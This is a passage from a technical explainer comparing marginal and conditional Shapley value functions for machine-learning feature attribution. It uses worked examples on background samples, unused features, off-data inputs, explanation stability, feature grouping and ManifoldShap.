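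Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats every correlation as a causal link in both directions at once. The arithmetic is right, but any Shapley value for two features is an average over two orders, whatever the value function. The marginal credits are also such an average, though in this example both orders give 2 and 0. The identity alone therefore isn't evidence of a hidden causal assumption. Readers make a causal assumption only if they interpret 1.6 as the effect of x₂ on x₁, rather than as the best guess of the output from x₂ alone.

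Later papers still disagree. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), published a month after Rozenfeld's paper but not as a reply to it, considers conditional values preferable in many situations and suggests that most software uses marginal values because they are easier to compute. Ease of computation isn't the only reason, though. In a GitHub discussion, one of SHAP's authors cited the paper by Janzing and colleagues and described the default method as "interventional (causal)". In 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* called the conditional formulation standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* called the marginal one dominant.

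### The background sample decides the comparison

Marginal credits add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the background sample. Changing the sample therefore changes what the credits explain. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the credits as explaining why the output is f(x) rather than the average, and adds that there may be no possible case with the average output. For example, if a model outputs 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half, the average is 0.5, but nobody gets that output.

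Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the comparison group deliberately. A student who wonders why a grading program gave an essay a B+ probably wants it compared with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. They tried this on a loan-default model that rejected a high-income borrower with a score of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the explanation attributed 0.10 of the difference to the number of recently opened accounts and 0.00 each to credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. When they used only accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, those three features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The borrower would have concluded from the first explanation that income and credit score played no part in the rejection.

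An average over a mixed background can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explain a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of day gets an average credit of only 3, but it gets the largest credit of any feature, positive or negative, in over 60 per cent of the comparisons with individual background cases. The credits from comparisons with busier and quieter hours cancel out. Because the marginal credit is an average of such comparisons, software can report their spread, or group the background cases that lead to similar credits, with little extra computation.

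The same spread gives a confidence interval. With 100 background cases, the 95 per cent interval for the hour's credit ran from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. Yet 100 cases is a common choice. TrustyAI's developers note that SHAP tutorials often use the first 100 training cases, which are as arbitrary as any other 100 and may lack rare values. The suggested background size for the R package kernelshap is 50 to 500 rows. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) finds that larger samples make both the credits and the ranking of features more stable, but doesn't identify a best size.

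A background sample can also exclude unrealistic combinations of feature values. In *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) accepts that the marginal approach's main practical weakness is that it can query f on inputs that hardly occur. Rozenfeld tries a remedy on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies, with a model that predicts how often a driver makes claims, partly from age and bonus-malus score. The score starts at 100 and goes down to 50 for drivers with good records, and few drivers aged 18 to 23 have had time to reach 50. Rozenfeld therefore explained each driver's prediction against a background of drivers of the same age. The credits for bonus-malus changed considerably, while those for the other features, apart from age, stayed almost the same.

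Age then gets no credit, because everyone in the comparison has the same age. Its influence moves into the average output, which now differs between age groups. Rozenfeld moves that part back to age, arguing that age affects the bonus-malus score and not the reverse. That is plausible for these two features, but the argument of Janzing and colleagues had made this kind of assumption about the world unnecessary.

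### One reference case instead of many

In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) prefer to compare with a single reference case, a method they call Baseline Shapley. They point out that Shapley's uniqueness proof starts from a given value function v, so it can't justify any one of the many value functions researchers use. They restate the axioms as requirements on f and add two more. Affine scale invariance requires that the credits stay the same when, for example, a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit in the model, the case and the reference. Demand monotonicity requires that raising a feature's value never reduce its credit if f never falls when that feature rises. Under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets all these requirements.

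This uniqueness depends on choosing demand monotonicity as a requirement. If proportionality replaces it, the only possible method is Integrated Gradients. Proportionality says that when f depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the credits must be proportional to the features' values. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, the case (5, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add up to 216. Nothing about the function makes either requirement more compelling.

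A single reference makes the comparison explicit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a rejected loan applicant a reference with the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change, such as education. Often there is no obvious reference, so they suggest averaging over random ones. If these come from the data, this is the marginal approach. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers to start from the average output for the same reason, that a single reference can be arbitrary.

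### The symmetry objection

According to Sundararajan and Najmi, averaging over references can give different credit to two features that have the same value and that the function treats identically. In their example, f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. For the case (2, 2), the first feature gets a credit of 1 − p and the second gets 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the credits are 0.1 and 0.9. Conditioning doesn't help, because the two approaches agree when features are independent. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) confirms that marginal Shapley values are guaranteed to treat such features alike only if their marginal distributions are identical.

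Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal credits are correct. The credits account for the difference between the output and its average, and a value far from its own average contributes more to that difference. A value of 2 is ordinary for the first feature but unusual for the second. They also note that the symmetry axiom still holds for v, which isn't symmetric here because knowing only the first feature gives a different average output from knowing only the second.

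The reply seems right for explaining a deviation from the average. It is less satisfactory for finding out how a model treats people. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a removal firm's model recommends only applicants who are both male and good at lifting. Among the applicants, 90 per cent are male and 50 per cent are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because most of the people he is compared with are also men. If he is compared only with a woman who isn't a good lifter, each feature gets 0.5.

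## Why condition on the known features instead?

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and predicts a 5 per cent risk of default for applicants with a high income and 15 per cent for those with a low income. Half of the 100 applicants in the earlier example have a high income, so the average prediction is 10 per cent. Of the 50 homeowners, 40 have a high income, so the average prediction for homeowners is 7 per cent. Someone who knows only that an applicant owns a home should therefore expect the model to predict a risk of about 7 per cent. The conditional approach sets v to 7 per cent when only home ownership is known, while the marginal approach leaves it at 10 per cent.

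*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* justifies the conditional average as the best guess of f(x) for someone who knows only the features in S. For any guess c, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S] - c\big)^2$$

The first part is the same for every guess, and the second is zero only when c is the conditional average. For homeowners, the expected squared error is 16 for a guess of 7 and 25 for a guess of 10.

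### The argument from the axioms of probability

Covert and colleagues argue from the meaning of a model's output that the conditional average is also the only coherent choice. A classifier trained on past loans estimates the probability of default given all of an applicant's features, so f(x) can be written as q(y | x), where y stands for default and q is an estimate that may be wrong. They propose reading v(S) the same way, as q(y | x_S), the probability of default given only the features in S.

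Probabilities for different sets of features constrain each other. Covert and colleagues call a removal rule consistent with a distribution q(X) of the features if its outputs obey two laws:

- Countable additivity: the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.
- Bayes' rule, by which they mean the definition of conditional probability: P(A | B) = P(A, B) / P(B).

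For a given f and q(X), exactly one removal rule is consistent. The proof is short when the features are discrete. An applicant who defaults has exactly one combination of missing values, so additivity gives the first line below. The definition of conditional probability splits each term into two factors, which gives the second line. The first factor is the model's output for a complete case, which gives the third.

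$$\begin{aligned} q(y\mid x_S) &= \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y, x_{\bar S}\mid x_S) \\ &= \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y\mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S) \\ &= \sum_{x_{\bar S}} f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S) \end{aligned}$$

The last line is the conditional average of f, and every step leading to it is forced. The proof also shows that removing features in two stages gives the same result as removing them all at once. A similar derivation, with expected values in place of probabilities, covers models that predict a quantity, such as the number of bicycle rentals.

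The marginal approach breaks these laws in the loan example. It gives each of the 50 homeowners a 10 per cent risk, for a total of 5 expected defaults. But the model predicts a 5 per cent risk for 40 of them and 15 per cent for the other 10, which adds up to 3.5 expected defaults.

q(X) need not be the real distribution, so some other rules are consistent with an imaginary one. Fixed reference values fit a population in which everybody has those values, and independent draws fit one in which all features are independent. Joint draws, the usual marginal approach, generally fit no population. In the earlier example with f = x₁x₂ and a correlation of 0.8, they give v(∅) = 0.8, but v({1}) = 0 whatever the value of x₁. A population can't average 0.8 if every group sharing a value of x₁ averages 0. Covert and colleagues regard the real distribution as the natural choice for q(X), which gives the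 conditional approach.

The proof is sound, but it depends on interpreting v(S) as a probability given partial knowledge. For Janzing and colleagues, v(S) is the average output after someone sets the inputs in S, so each S describes a different intervention. Averages from different interventions don't have to be consistent with a single population. The proof therefore rules out the marginal approach only when v(S) is meant to describe what to expect given partial knowledge.

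### What the credits measure when the model is right

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, consider a classifier that has learned the true probabilities, so that f(x) = p(y | x). The conditional value function then becomes

$$v(S) = \int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\, p(y\mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S} = \int p(y, x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\, dx_{\bar S} = p(y\mid x_S)$$

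The product of the two factors in the first integral is the joint probability of the label and the missing values. Integrating over the missing values leaves the probability of the label given the known features. If the bank's model is right, 7 per cent is the real default rate among homeowners, and the credit for home ownership is the average change in the probability of default when that feature becomes known.

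Covert and colleagues derive similar results for methods that explain the model's error. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With a model that has learned the true probabilities and conditional removal, v(S) is then

$$v(S) = \log p(y\mid x_S) = \log p(y) + \log\frac{p(y\mid x_S)}{p(y)}$$

The last term is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much less surprising the outcome is once the features in S are known. If a homeowner repays the loan, knowing about the home provides log₂(0.93/0.90), or about 0.05 bits. If the homeowner defaults, it provides log₂(0.07/0.10), or about −0.51 bits, because owning a home had made default look less likely. The average over the population is the mutual information between the outcome and the features in S, a standard measure of predictive power. Some methods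 compare the output from partial features with f's own full output. For these methods, the average measures information about the model's output instead of the real outcome, even if the model is inaccurate.

Real models only approximate the true probabilities, so Frye and colleagues checked their result on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on ten yes-or-no features, such as the use of mushrooms or ecstasy, to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD. The forest was right for 82.2 per cent of people in the test set, where the classes were split 57 to 43. Because all the features were binary, Frye and colleagues could fill in missing values from real people who matched exactly on the known features.

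They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and computed Shapley values, using each forest's accuracy as v(S). They measured accuracy as the average probability a forest gave to the true answer. This needs no rule for filling in values, because each forest uses only the features it was trained on. The credits agreed with the original forest's conditional credits, averaged over people, but not with its marginal credits. Path-dependent TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal credits.

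The agreement suggests that an ordinary forest can be accurate enough for the result to hold approximately, at least on a small dataset and for averages over many people. It doesn't show that the conditional approach is right, because retraining measures how well the features predict LSD use, which is also what conditional credits measure in theory. The comparison therefore favoured conditional credits, much as the linear formula favoured marginal credits in the experiments of Janzing and colleagues.

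### Models that agree on all real data

The conditional approach gives two models identical explanations if their outputs match on every input that occurs in the population, even if they differ on other inputs. This is a stronger version of implementation invariance. Suppose a loan form asks for both monthly and annual income. One model might use the monthly figure, another the annual figure and a third their average, and all three would treat every real applicant identically. The marginal approach would give all the credit to monthly income for the first model, all to annual income for the second, and half to each for the third. The conditional approach would give half to each for all three models.

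Which of two highly correlated features a model relies on can be an accident of training. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) point out in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* that some training methods use such features very unequally, so nobody can predict which one will look important.

Frye and colleagues show how this can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, using 13 features. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The new model was equally accurate and made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people, presumably because features such as marital status carry much of the same information as sex. The marginal credit for sex fell to zero, while the conditional credits stayed similar.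 An auditor who saw only the marginal credits would conclude that the new model's predictions were unrelated to sex, although almost all of them were the same as before.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The main objection is that the conditional approach can give credit to a feature that f ignores, as it did in the earlier example with f = 2x₁. Janzing and colleagues give a starker case. Two features are always equal, and both are 0 or both are 1 with equal probability. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the case (1, 1), v is ½ when nothing is known and 1 as soon as either feature is known, so the unused feature gets

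$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

The feature that the model does use also gets ¼. Under the marginal approach, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditioning on the known features could mislead fairness audits. Even if a lender's model doesn't use a prohibited feature, a large attribution to that feature could convince people that the model is sensitive to it. In their diabetes data, a linear model had coefficients of zero for seven of the ten features, but the conditional approach gave attributions to the unused features too. Some of that attribution may be estimation error, because few of the 442 patients share exact values.

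Conditioning can also give zero credit to a feature the model uses. Suppose f = x₁ − 1.5x₂, with the same normal features and correlation of 0.8 as before, and consider the case (1, 1). The conditional outputs are 0 with nothing known, −0.2 with x₁, −0.7 with x₂ and −0.5 with both. Learning x₁ lowers the expected output by 0.2 if x₁ comes first and raises it by 0.2 if x₁ comes second, so its credit is ½(−0.2) + ½(−0.5 + 0.7) = 0, whereas its marginal credit is 1. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) note in *Null importance* that a Shapley value of zero doesn't imply that a feature contributes nothing to v.

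Statisticians had already met this problem when studying how uncertain inputs affect a simulation's output. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) considers f = x₁ with a second input, x₂, that is unused but has correlation ρ with x₁. It derives shares of the output's variance of 1 − ρ²/2 for x₁ and ρ²/2 for x₂, so at a correlation of 0.8 the unused input gets 32 per cent. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls this "Shapley's joke" and proposes a different way to divide the variance that gives such inputs zero.

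These results don't violate Shapley's dummy axiom, although they appear to, because that axiom is about v. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, learning x₂ first raises v from ½ to 1, so the axiom doesn't apply to x₂. The results do violate the dummy property, which is about f. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this property as a new axiom proposed by Sundararajan and Najmi. Janzing and colleagues also accept that Shapley's axioms hold for v, but argue that people who want an explanation care about f.

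Under the conditional approach, an unused feature is guaranteed zero credit if it is independent of all the others, because learning its value then never changes the expected output of f. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) states a similar axiom, which requires zero credit only if neither f nor the density of the data varies with the feature.

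Conditional credits are linear when every explanation covers the same features. Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity, but their example changes the list of features between explanations. In it, almost everybody has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, while one rare case has x = y = 5. They explain y² using only y, which gives y a credit of 22.5 for the rare case, and x using only x, which gives y nothing. They explain the sum y² + x using both features, which gives y 13.25 instead of 22.5. If all three explanations cover both features, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25.

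### Changing what is known

Defenders of the conditional approach reply that knowing a feature can be informative about a prediction even if the model doesn't use that feature. Mase, Owen and Seiler describe this as the difference between changing a value and changing what is known. Their method, cohort Shapley, sets v(S) to the average output among people who resemble the applicant on the features in S. Adding a feature to S narrows this group without altering anyone's data, and the feature gets credit if the average changes.

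Conditioning on the known features can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Mase, Owen and Seiler consider this useful for detecting redlining, in which a lender disadvantages a racial group without using race, for instance by using neighbourhood. If race isn't an input, its marginal credit has to be zero, however differently the model treats people of different races. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) applies a conditional method, cohort Shapley, to data on COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The method needs only the tool's recorded predictions, so it can measure the effect of race without access to the algorithm and even if race wasn't an input.

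Chen, Janizek and colleagues demonstrate the same effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, the conditional method still gave it credit. They suggest using such credit to find bias from an excluded feature, though they note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies. They add that the dummy property isn't always desirable. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response may want to credit every informative gene, including those a given model doesn't use.

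The reply is convincing for these purposes, but it means that the credits don't describe the program alone. Editing a person's body mass index couldn't change that model's prediction. Covert and colleagues accept that unused features may appear important, and that people who want to know how a model calculates its predictions may prefer the marginal approach. Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend marginal credits for most applications of explainable AI, because the goal there is usually to explain the model itself. If a model has learned the true probabilities, then v(S) = p(y | x_S), which doesn't contain f. The credits then describe the population, and they would be the same for any other model that had learned those probabilities.

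The concession matters most in the fairness cases that defenders cite. In the census experiment, the conditional credits were similar whether or not the model responded to the entry for sex. Such credits can show that predictions correlate with sex, but a lender that had stopped using sex as an input couldn't use them to prove it.

A feature can also get conditional credit when it adds nothing to the others. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds no information about the outcome, but it still gets credit from the orders in which it becomes known before X₃.

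Finally, the credits depend on which features the explanation includes, even if the model doesn't use them. Suppose the example with f = x₁ has k identical features instead of two. Whichever becomes known first raises v from ½ to 1, so each gets a credit of 1/(2k). With ten such features, the only one the model uses gets 0.05, down from 0.5 when it is the only feature in the explanation. An analyst could therefore make a feature look unimportant by adding columns the model doesn't use, although the feature's marginal credit would stay at 0.5.

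## What happens when a model is queried on inputs that could not occur?

Columns that the model doesn't use have no effect on marginal credits. But those credits do depend on the model's output for combinations of values that nobody has, which may never matter to a real applicant. Suppose an applicant is 22 years old and the method treats years in the current job as missing. The marginal approach fills in the value from a random applicant, which may be 30 years. The model then scores a 22-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job.

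A combination like this is an off-data input, meaning one that never or hardly ever occurs in the population the training data came from. Most off-data inputs are improbable rather than impossible, and many arise because features are correlated. For example, if x₁ = 2 in the earlier pair of standard normal features with correlation 0.8, then x₂ averages 1.6 and lies between 0.4 and 2.8 about 95 per cent of the time. The marginal approach draws x₂ from the whole population, so about two thirds of its draws fall outside that range.

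Frye and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. If a few hidden quantities determine many features, those features have to satisfy certain relations. For example, a shellfish's length and weight both depend mostly on its overall size. Inputs that satisfy these relations form the data manifold, hence the terms "on-manifold" and "off-manifold". An input that combines the length of a large shellfish with the weight of a small one is off-manifold.

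Training does little to control a model's output on inputs that could not occur. A training algorithm looks for a model with a small average error on real cases, and an input that never occurs adds nothing to that average. Two models that differ only on such inputs therefore have the same error, however much data there is. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour outside the data as extrapolation. This behaviour depends on the type of model and on details of the training. For example, if two columns are always equal, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients will use both equally, while a decision tree may use whichever comes first. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time, also queries the model on inputs that could not occur.

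### One set of predictions, many explanations

Two models can give the same output for every input that can occur and still have different marginal credits, like the earlier loan models that used monthly or annual income. In a simpler example, suppose x₁ always equals x₂ and both have a mean of 0. For the input (1, 1), the marginal credits are (2, 0) for the model 2x₁ and (0, 2) for the model 2x₂, while the conditional credits are (1, 1) for both.

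These two models belong to a larger family, which Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*, use in a similar example:

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1+\alpha)\,x_1 + (1-\alpha)\,x_2$$

The model (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ outputs 2x₁ when the features are equal, whatever the value of α. Its marginal credits for the case (1, 1) are 1 + α and 1 − α. The example limits α to values from 0 to 1, but the data don't rule out α = 10, which gives the model 11x₁ − 9x₂ and credits of 11 and −9.

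The earlier pair of features that are both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, shows exactly where the freedom comes from. Take any model whose output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Call its outputs at the two impossible inputs a = f(1, 0) and b = f(0, 1). For the case (1, 1), the marginal value function is ½ with nothing known, ½ + a/2 with only x₁ known, ½ + b/2 with only x₂ known, and 1 with both known. The credits are

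$$\phi_1 = \frac14 + \frac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac14 + \frac{b-a}{4}$$

They always add up to ½, but the split depends entirely on a and b, the model's outputs for two inputs that never occur. If a = 1 and b = 0, the first feature gets the full ½. If a = b, each feature gets ¼, which is also what the conditional method gives for every such model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives an example in which one cannot infer anything about a model's other outputs on real data from marginal credits. However the model behaves on real data, provided it still makes the prediction being explained, some set of outputs for inputs that could not occur would produce the same credits. A model's owner can also choose those outputs to hide which features drive its predictions on real data.

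Ordinary training can unintentionally produce models with different explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) covers features that play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping two of them inside a model swaps their credits but leaves the model's average error unchanged. Under mild conditions, a randomized training algorithm can therefore produce models that rank the two features in either order. The theorem concerns only the order, so the difference between the credits could be tiny.

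In gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each split chooses one of several correlated features, and the choice depends on tiny numerical differences. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that a new random seed, learning rate or tree depth can swap correlated features in a SHAP ranking while accuracy hardly changes. The paper proposes training many varied models and averaging their SHAP values, which is more stable but no longer describes the one model that a bank uses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions on a dataset. In 35.4 per cent of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5.

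### Small differences between models, large differences between credits

Few pairs of trained models agree perfectly, so a more practical question is whether models with similar predictions get similar explanations. Miroshnikov and colleagues measure the distance between two models f and g by the root mean square difference between their outputs on real data. For conditional Shapley values, they prove that the explanations are never further apart than the models:

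$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\sum_i\big(\phi_i^{f}(X)-\phi_i^{g}(X)\big)^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big(f(X)-g(X)\big)^2}$$

Marginal Shapley values have no such guarantee. They are stable only under a distance that also measures how much the models differ on inputs that combine features from two independent cases.

One of their examples shows how large the gap can become. Two features share a component with variance 1, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model is f = 10(x₁ − x₂). The shared component cancels, so on real data the output is typically about 0.14 in size, and the model is close to one that always outputs 0. But its marginal credits, 10x₁ and −10x₂, are typically about 10 in size. If the noise shrinks and the factor 10 grows at a suitable rate, the outputs approach zero while the credits grow without limit.

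If some spliced inputs fall where real data never occur, two models can agree on all real data and still have different credits, as in the binary example. If the spliced inputs can all occur but are rare, the credits depend only on how the models behave on real data, but small differences between models can produce large differences in their credits. For some distributions, this amplification has no upper limit. Marginal explanations are then discontinuous, meaning that a series of models can get ever closer to a target model on real data without their credits approaching the target's.

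Miroshnikov and colleagues also tested this on trained models. In their simulation, a hidden variable almost determines both x₁ and x₂, while x₃ is independent of them. The true output is 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, so x₁ plays no direct part. They trained five gradient-boosting models on versions of the data with slightly different amounts of noise in x₁ and x₂. On a common test set, each model's distance from the true function was only 4 or 5 per cent of the typical size of the output. The table shows the typical size of the marginal credits for four of the models. (The paper's row for the fifth repeats figures from another row.)

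| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ and x₂ as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.000 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Trained with no noise in x₁ and x₂ | 0.674 | 0.000 | 0.674 |
| Noise level 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.385 | 0.681 |
| Noise level 0.0025 | 0.285 | 0.461 | 0.680 |
| Noise level 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.627 | 0.678 |

The model trained without noise uses x₁ and ignores x₂, the reverse of the true function. Its credits differ from the true function's credits about 14 times as much as its predictions differ from the true function's predictions. The marginal credits describe each model correctly, but an analyst using them to learn about the world would draw a different conclusion from each model.

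### Grouping dependent features

The last column of the table is far more stable because it treats x₁ and x₂ as a single player in the Shapley calculation. Both are known or both are missing, so the method never combines x₁ from one input with x₂ from an unrelated one. If the groups are independent of each other, the marginal and conditional approaches give each group the same credit, and the stability guarantee for conditional values applies to both. The group gets 2 for both models, 2x₁ and 2x₂.

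Adding up the individual credits of a group's features doesn't always give the credit the group would get as a single player. Suppose f = x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with correlation 0.8 and x₃ is independent of both, with a mean of 0. For the case (1, 1, 1), the marginal credits of x₁ and x₂ add up to 0.5, but their conditional credits add up to about 0.37. If x₁ and x₂ form one player, that player gets 0.5 under both approaches. Grouping also saves computation because there are far fewer sets to evaluate.

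To find the groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster features by a measure of dependence that is 0 only when features are independent, so it also detects curved relationships. In a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, used to predict default, one cluster contained the amounts of six monthly bills. The credit limit received a larger attribution than any single bill, but a smaller one than the six bills together. A ranking of individual features would therefore have understated how much the model relied on past bills. Miroshnikov and colleagues argue that grouped reasons given to declined applicants would stay similar if a lender replaced its model with another that predicts about equally well.

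However, a group's credit doesn't show which of its members the model uses. The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value, divides the group's credit among its members, but under the marginal approach that division can be as unstable as without grouping. Groups in real data are also only approximately independent, so some difference between the two approaches remains.

### Wrong explanations of a perfect detector

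Off-data inputs can also distort the explanation of a single model. Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they knew why each outlier was unusual. They generated 10,000 points, each with 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the hidden value. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard method for detecting outliers, classified every point correctly.

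The right explanation of an outlier is that its first five features don't match the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five the largest credits. The share of marginal explanations that were wrong rose from a quarter with the least noise to two thirds with the most. The conditional approach made far fewer errors at every noise level.

The errors come from splicing together features from different points. Suppose the known features are a few of the ordinary ones, all reading about 0. The marginal approach takes the missing features from a random point, whose hidden value is 1 half of the time. When it is 1, the spliced input has some features near 0 and others near 1, so the detector reports an outlier. The method then attributes this artificial anomaly to the known features.

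The test is strict, because one misplaced feature makes an explanation wrong, and it favors the conditional approach in two ways. First, these outliers are unusual because they break a correlation, and the marginal approach ignores correlations. Second, Frye and colleagues drew the missing values from the exact conditional distribution, which nobody knows for real data. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be accurate on every real case while its marginal explanations often point to the wrong features.

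A second problem affects global credits, which Frye and colleagues compute by averaging the credits for the probability that the model gives to the true answer. Each feature's global credit should therefore be its share of the model's accuracy. In a small artificial example, severely ill patients get more intensive treatment and die more often, although treatment slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. Conditional global credits are positive for both severity and treatment, but the marginal global credit for treatment is negative, as if the model would be more accurate without it.

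The sign is negative because the prediction moves in the wrong direction. When only the treatment is known, the marginal approach draws severity at random, so intensive treatment lowers the predicted risk, but the patients who actually get intensive treatment are sicker and die more often. The marginal approach correctly describes how the model responds to treatment, and the mistake is to read the average as a share of accuracy. A neural network that classified abalone, a shellfish, as young or old from eight closely related physical measurements had the same problem, and one measurement got a large negative marginal credit.

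### Off-data behaviour as a property of the model

Defenders of the marginal approach can accept all these results. Miroshnikov and colleagues regard the use of off-data inputs as a consequence of what marginal credits are for, not as a flaw. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) likewise calls the approach true to the model because it queries any input, however implausible. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ are different programs, so explanations of the programs should differ too.

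The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two temperature sensors that have always agreed. If the first sensor breaks and sends 0, the output of 2x₁ drops to 0, while the output of 2x₂ is unaffected. An engineer could have learned which sensor each model depended on from the marginal credits of (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not from the conditional credits, which are (1, 1) for both models.

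This is a good reason to study off-data behaviour, but a weaker reason to rely on marginal credits for it. The sensor example works because the models are linear, so they respond to x₁ the same way everywhere. A neural network may respond quite differently to a random splice than to the particular input a future fault will produce. Frye and colleagues make a related objection, that random splicing isn't a controlled study of what a model depends on. An engineer worried about a broken sensor can test this directly by querying the model with that sensor set to 0.

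### Discarding the impossible inputs

A compromise is to splice inputs as the marginal approach does and throw away those that could not occur. Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq, Patrick Blöbaum and Lenon Minorics propose this in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* and call the method ManifoldShap. Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier defended the marginal approach together with Janzing. If setting one input leaves the others unchanged, as in that earlier work, the value function is

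$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\}\big]}{P\big((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big)}$$

Z is the region of inputs that the user considers realistic, and the indicator function **1** equals 1 for inputs inside Z and 0 otherwise. The user might define Z as every input whose estimated probability density exceeds some threshold, or as the smallest region that contains 99.9 per cent of the data. The user could also train a classifier to tell real cases from altered ones.

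ManifoldShap excludes inputs that are too rare, but it doesn't reweight the rest. In the example of the 100 loan applicants, every combination of housing and income occurs, so the method would discard nothing and give the same credits as the marginal approach.

The main benefit is that if two models differ by at most δ at every input in Z, their value functions also differ by at most δ, so no credit can change by more than 2δ, regardless of the models' outputs outside Z. Neither the marginal nor the conditional approach has this property. Even the conditional average includes the rare real cases outside Z, and a large enough output there can change it. Taufiq and colleagues show that their value function is as close as possible to the marginal one among those that average f over some distribution and have this robustness.

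One test of ManifoldShap used the function f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed features with correlation 0.85. The marginal approach gave x₁ the larger credit in all 500 cases. ManifoldShap wrongly gave x₂ the larger credit in 4 per cent of cases, and the conditional approach did so in more than 30 per cent. A second test added 5x₂ to the output, but only outside a region that contained 99.9 per cent of the data. The marginal approach then gave x₂ the larger credit in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10 per cent. An exact calculation with the same region would have left ManifoldShap's credits unchanged, so its increase presumably comes from estimation.

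The 4 per cent counts as a drawback because ManifoldShap can give credit to a feature that f never uses. Suppose a model uses only home ownership, and Z excludes renters with a mortgage. If an applicant is known to have a mortgage, only homeowners remain possible, so the mortgage gets credit. The dummy property, which gives unused features no credit, is guaranteed only if Z is a box, with a range for each feature that doesn't depend on the others. Taufiq and colleagues defend this by pointing out that another model could use the mortgage entry and still agree with f everywhere in Z.

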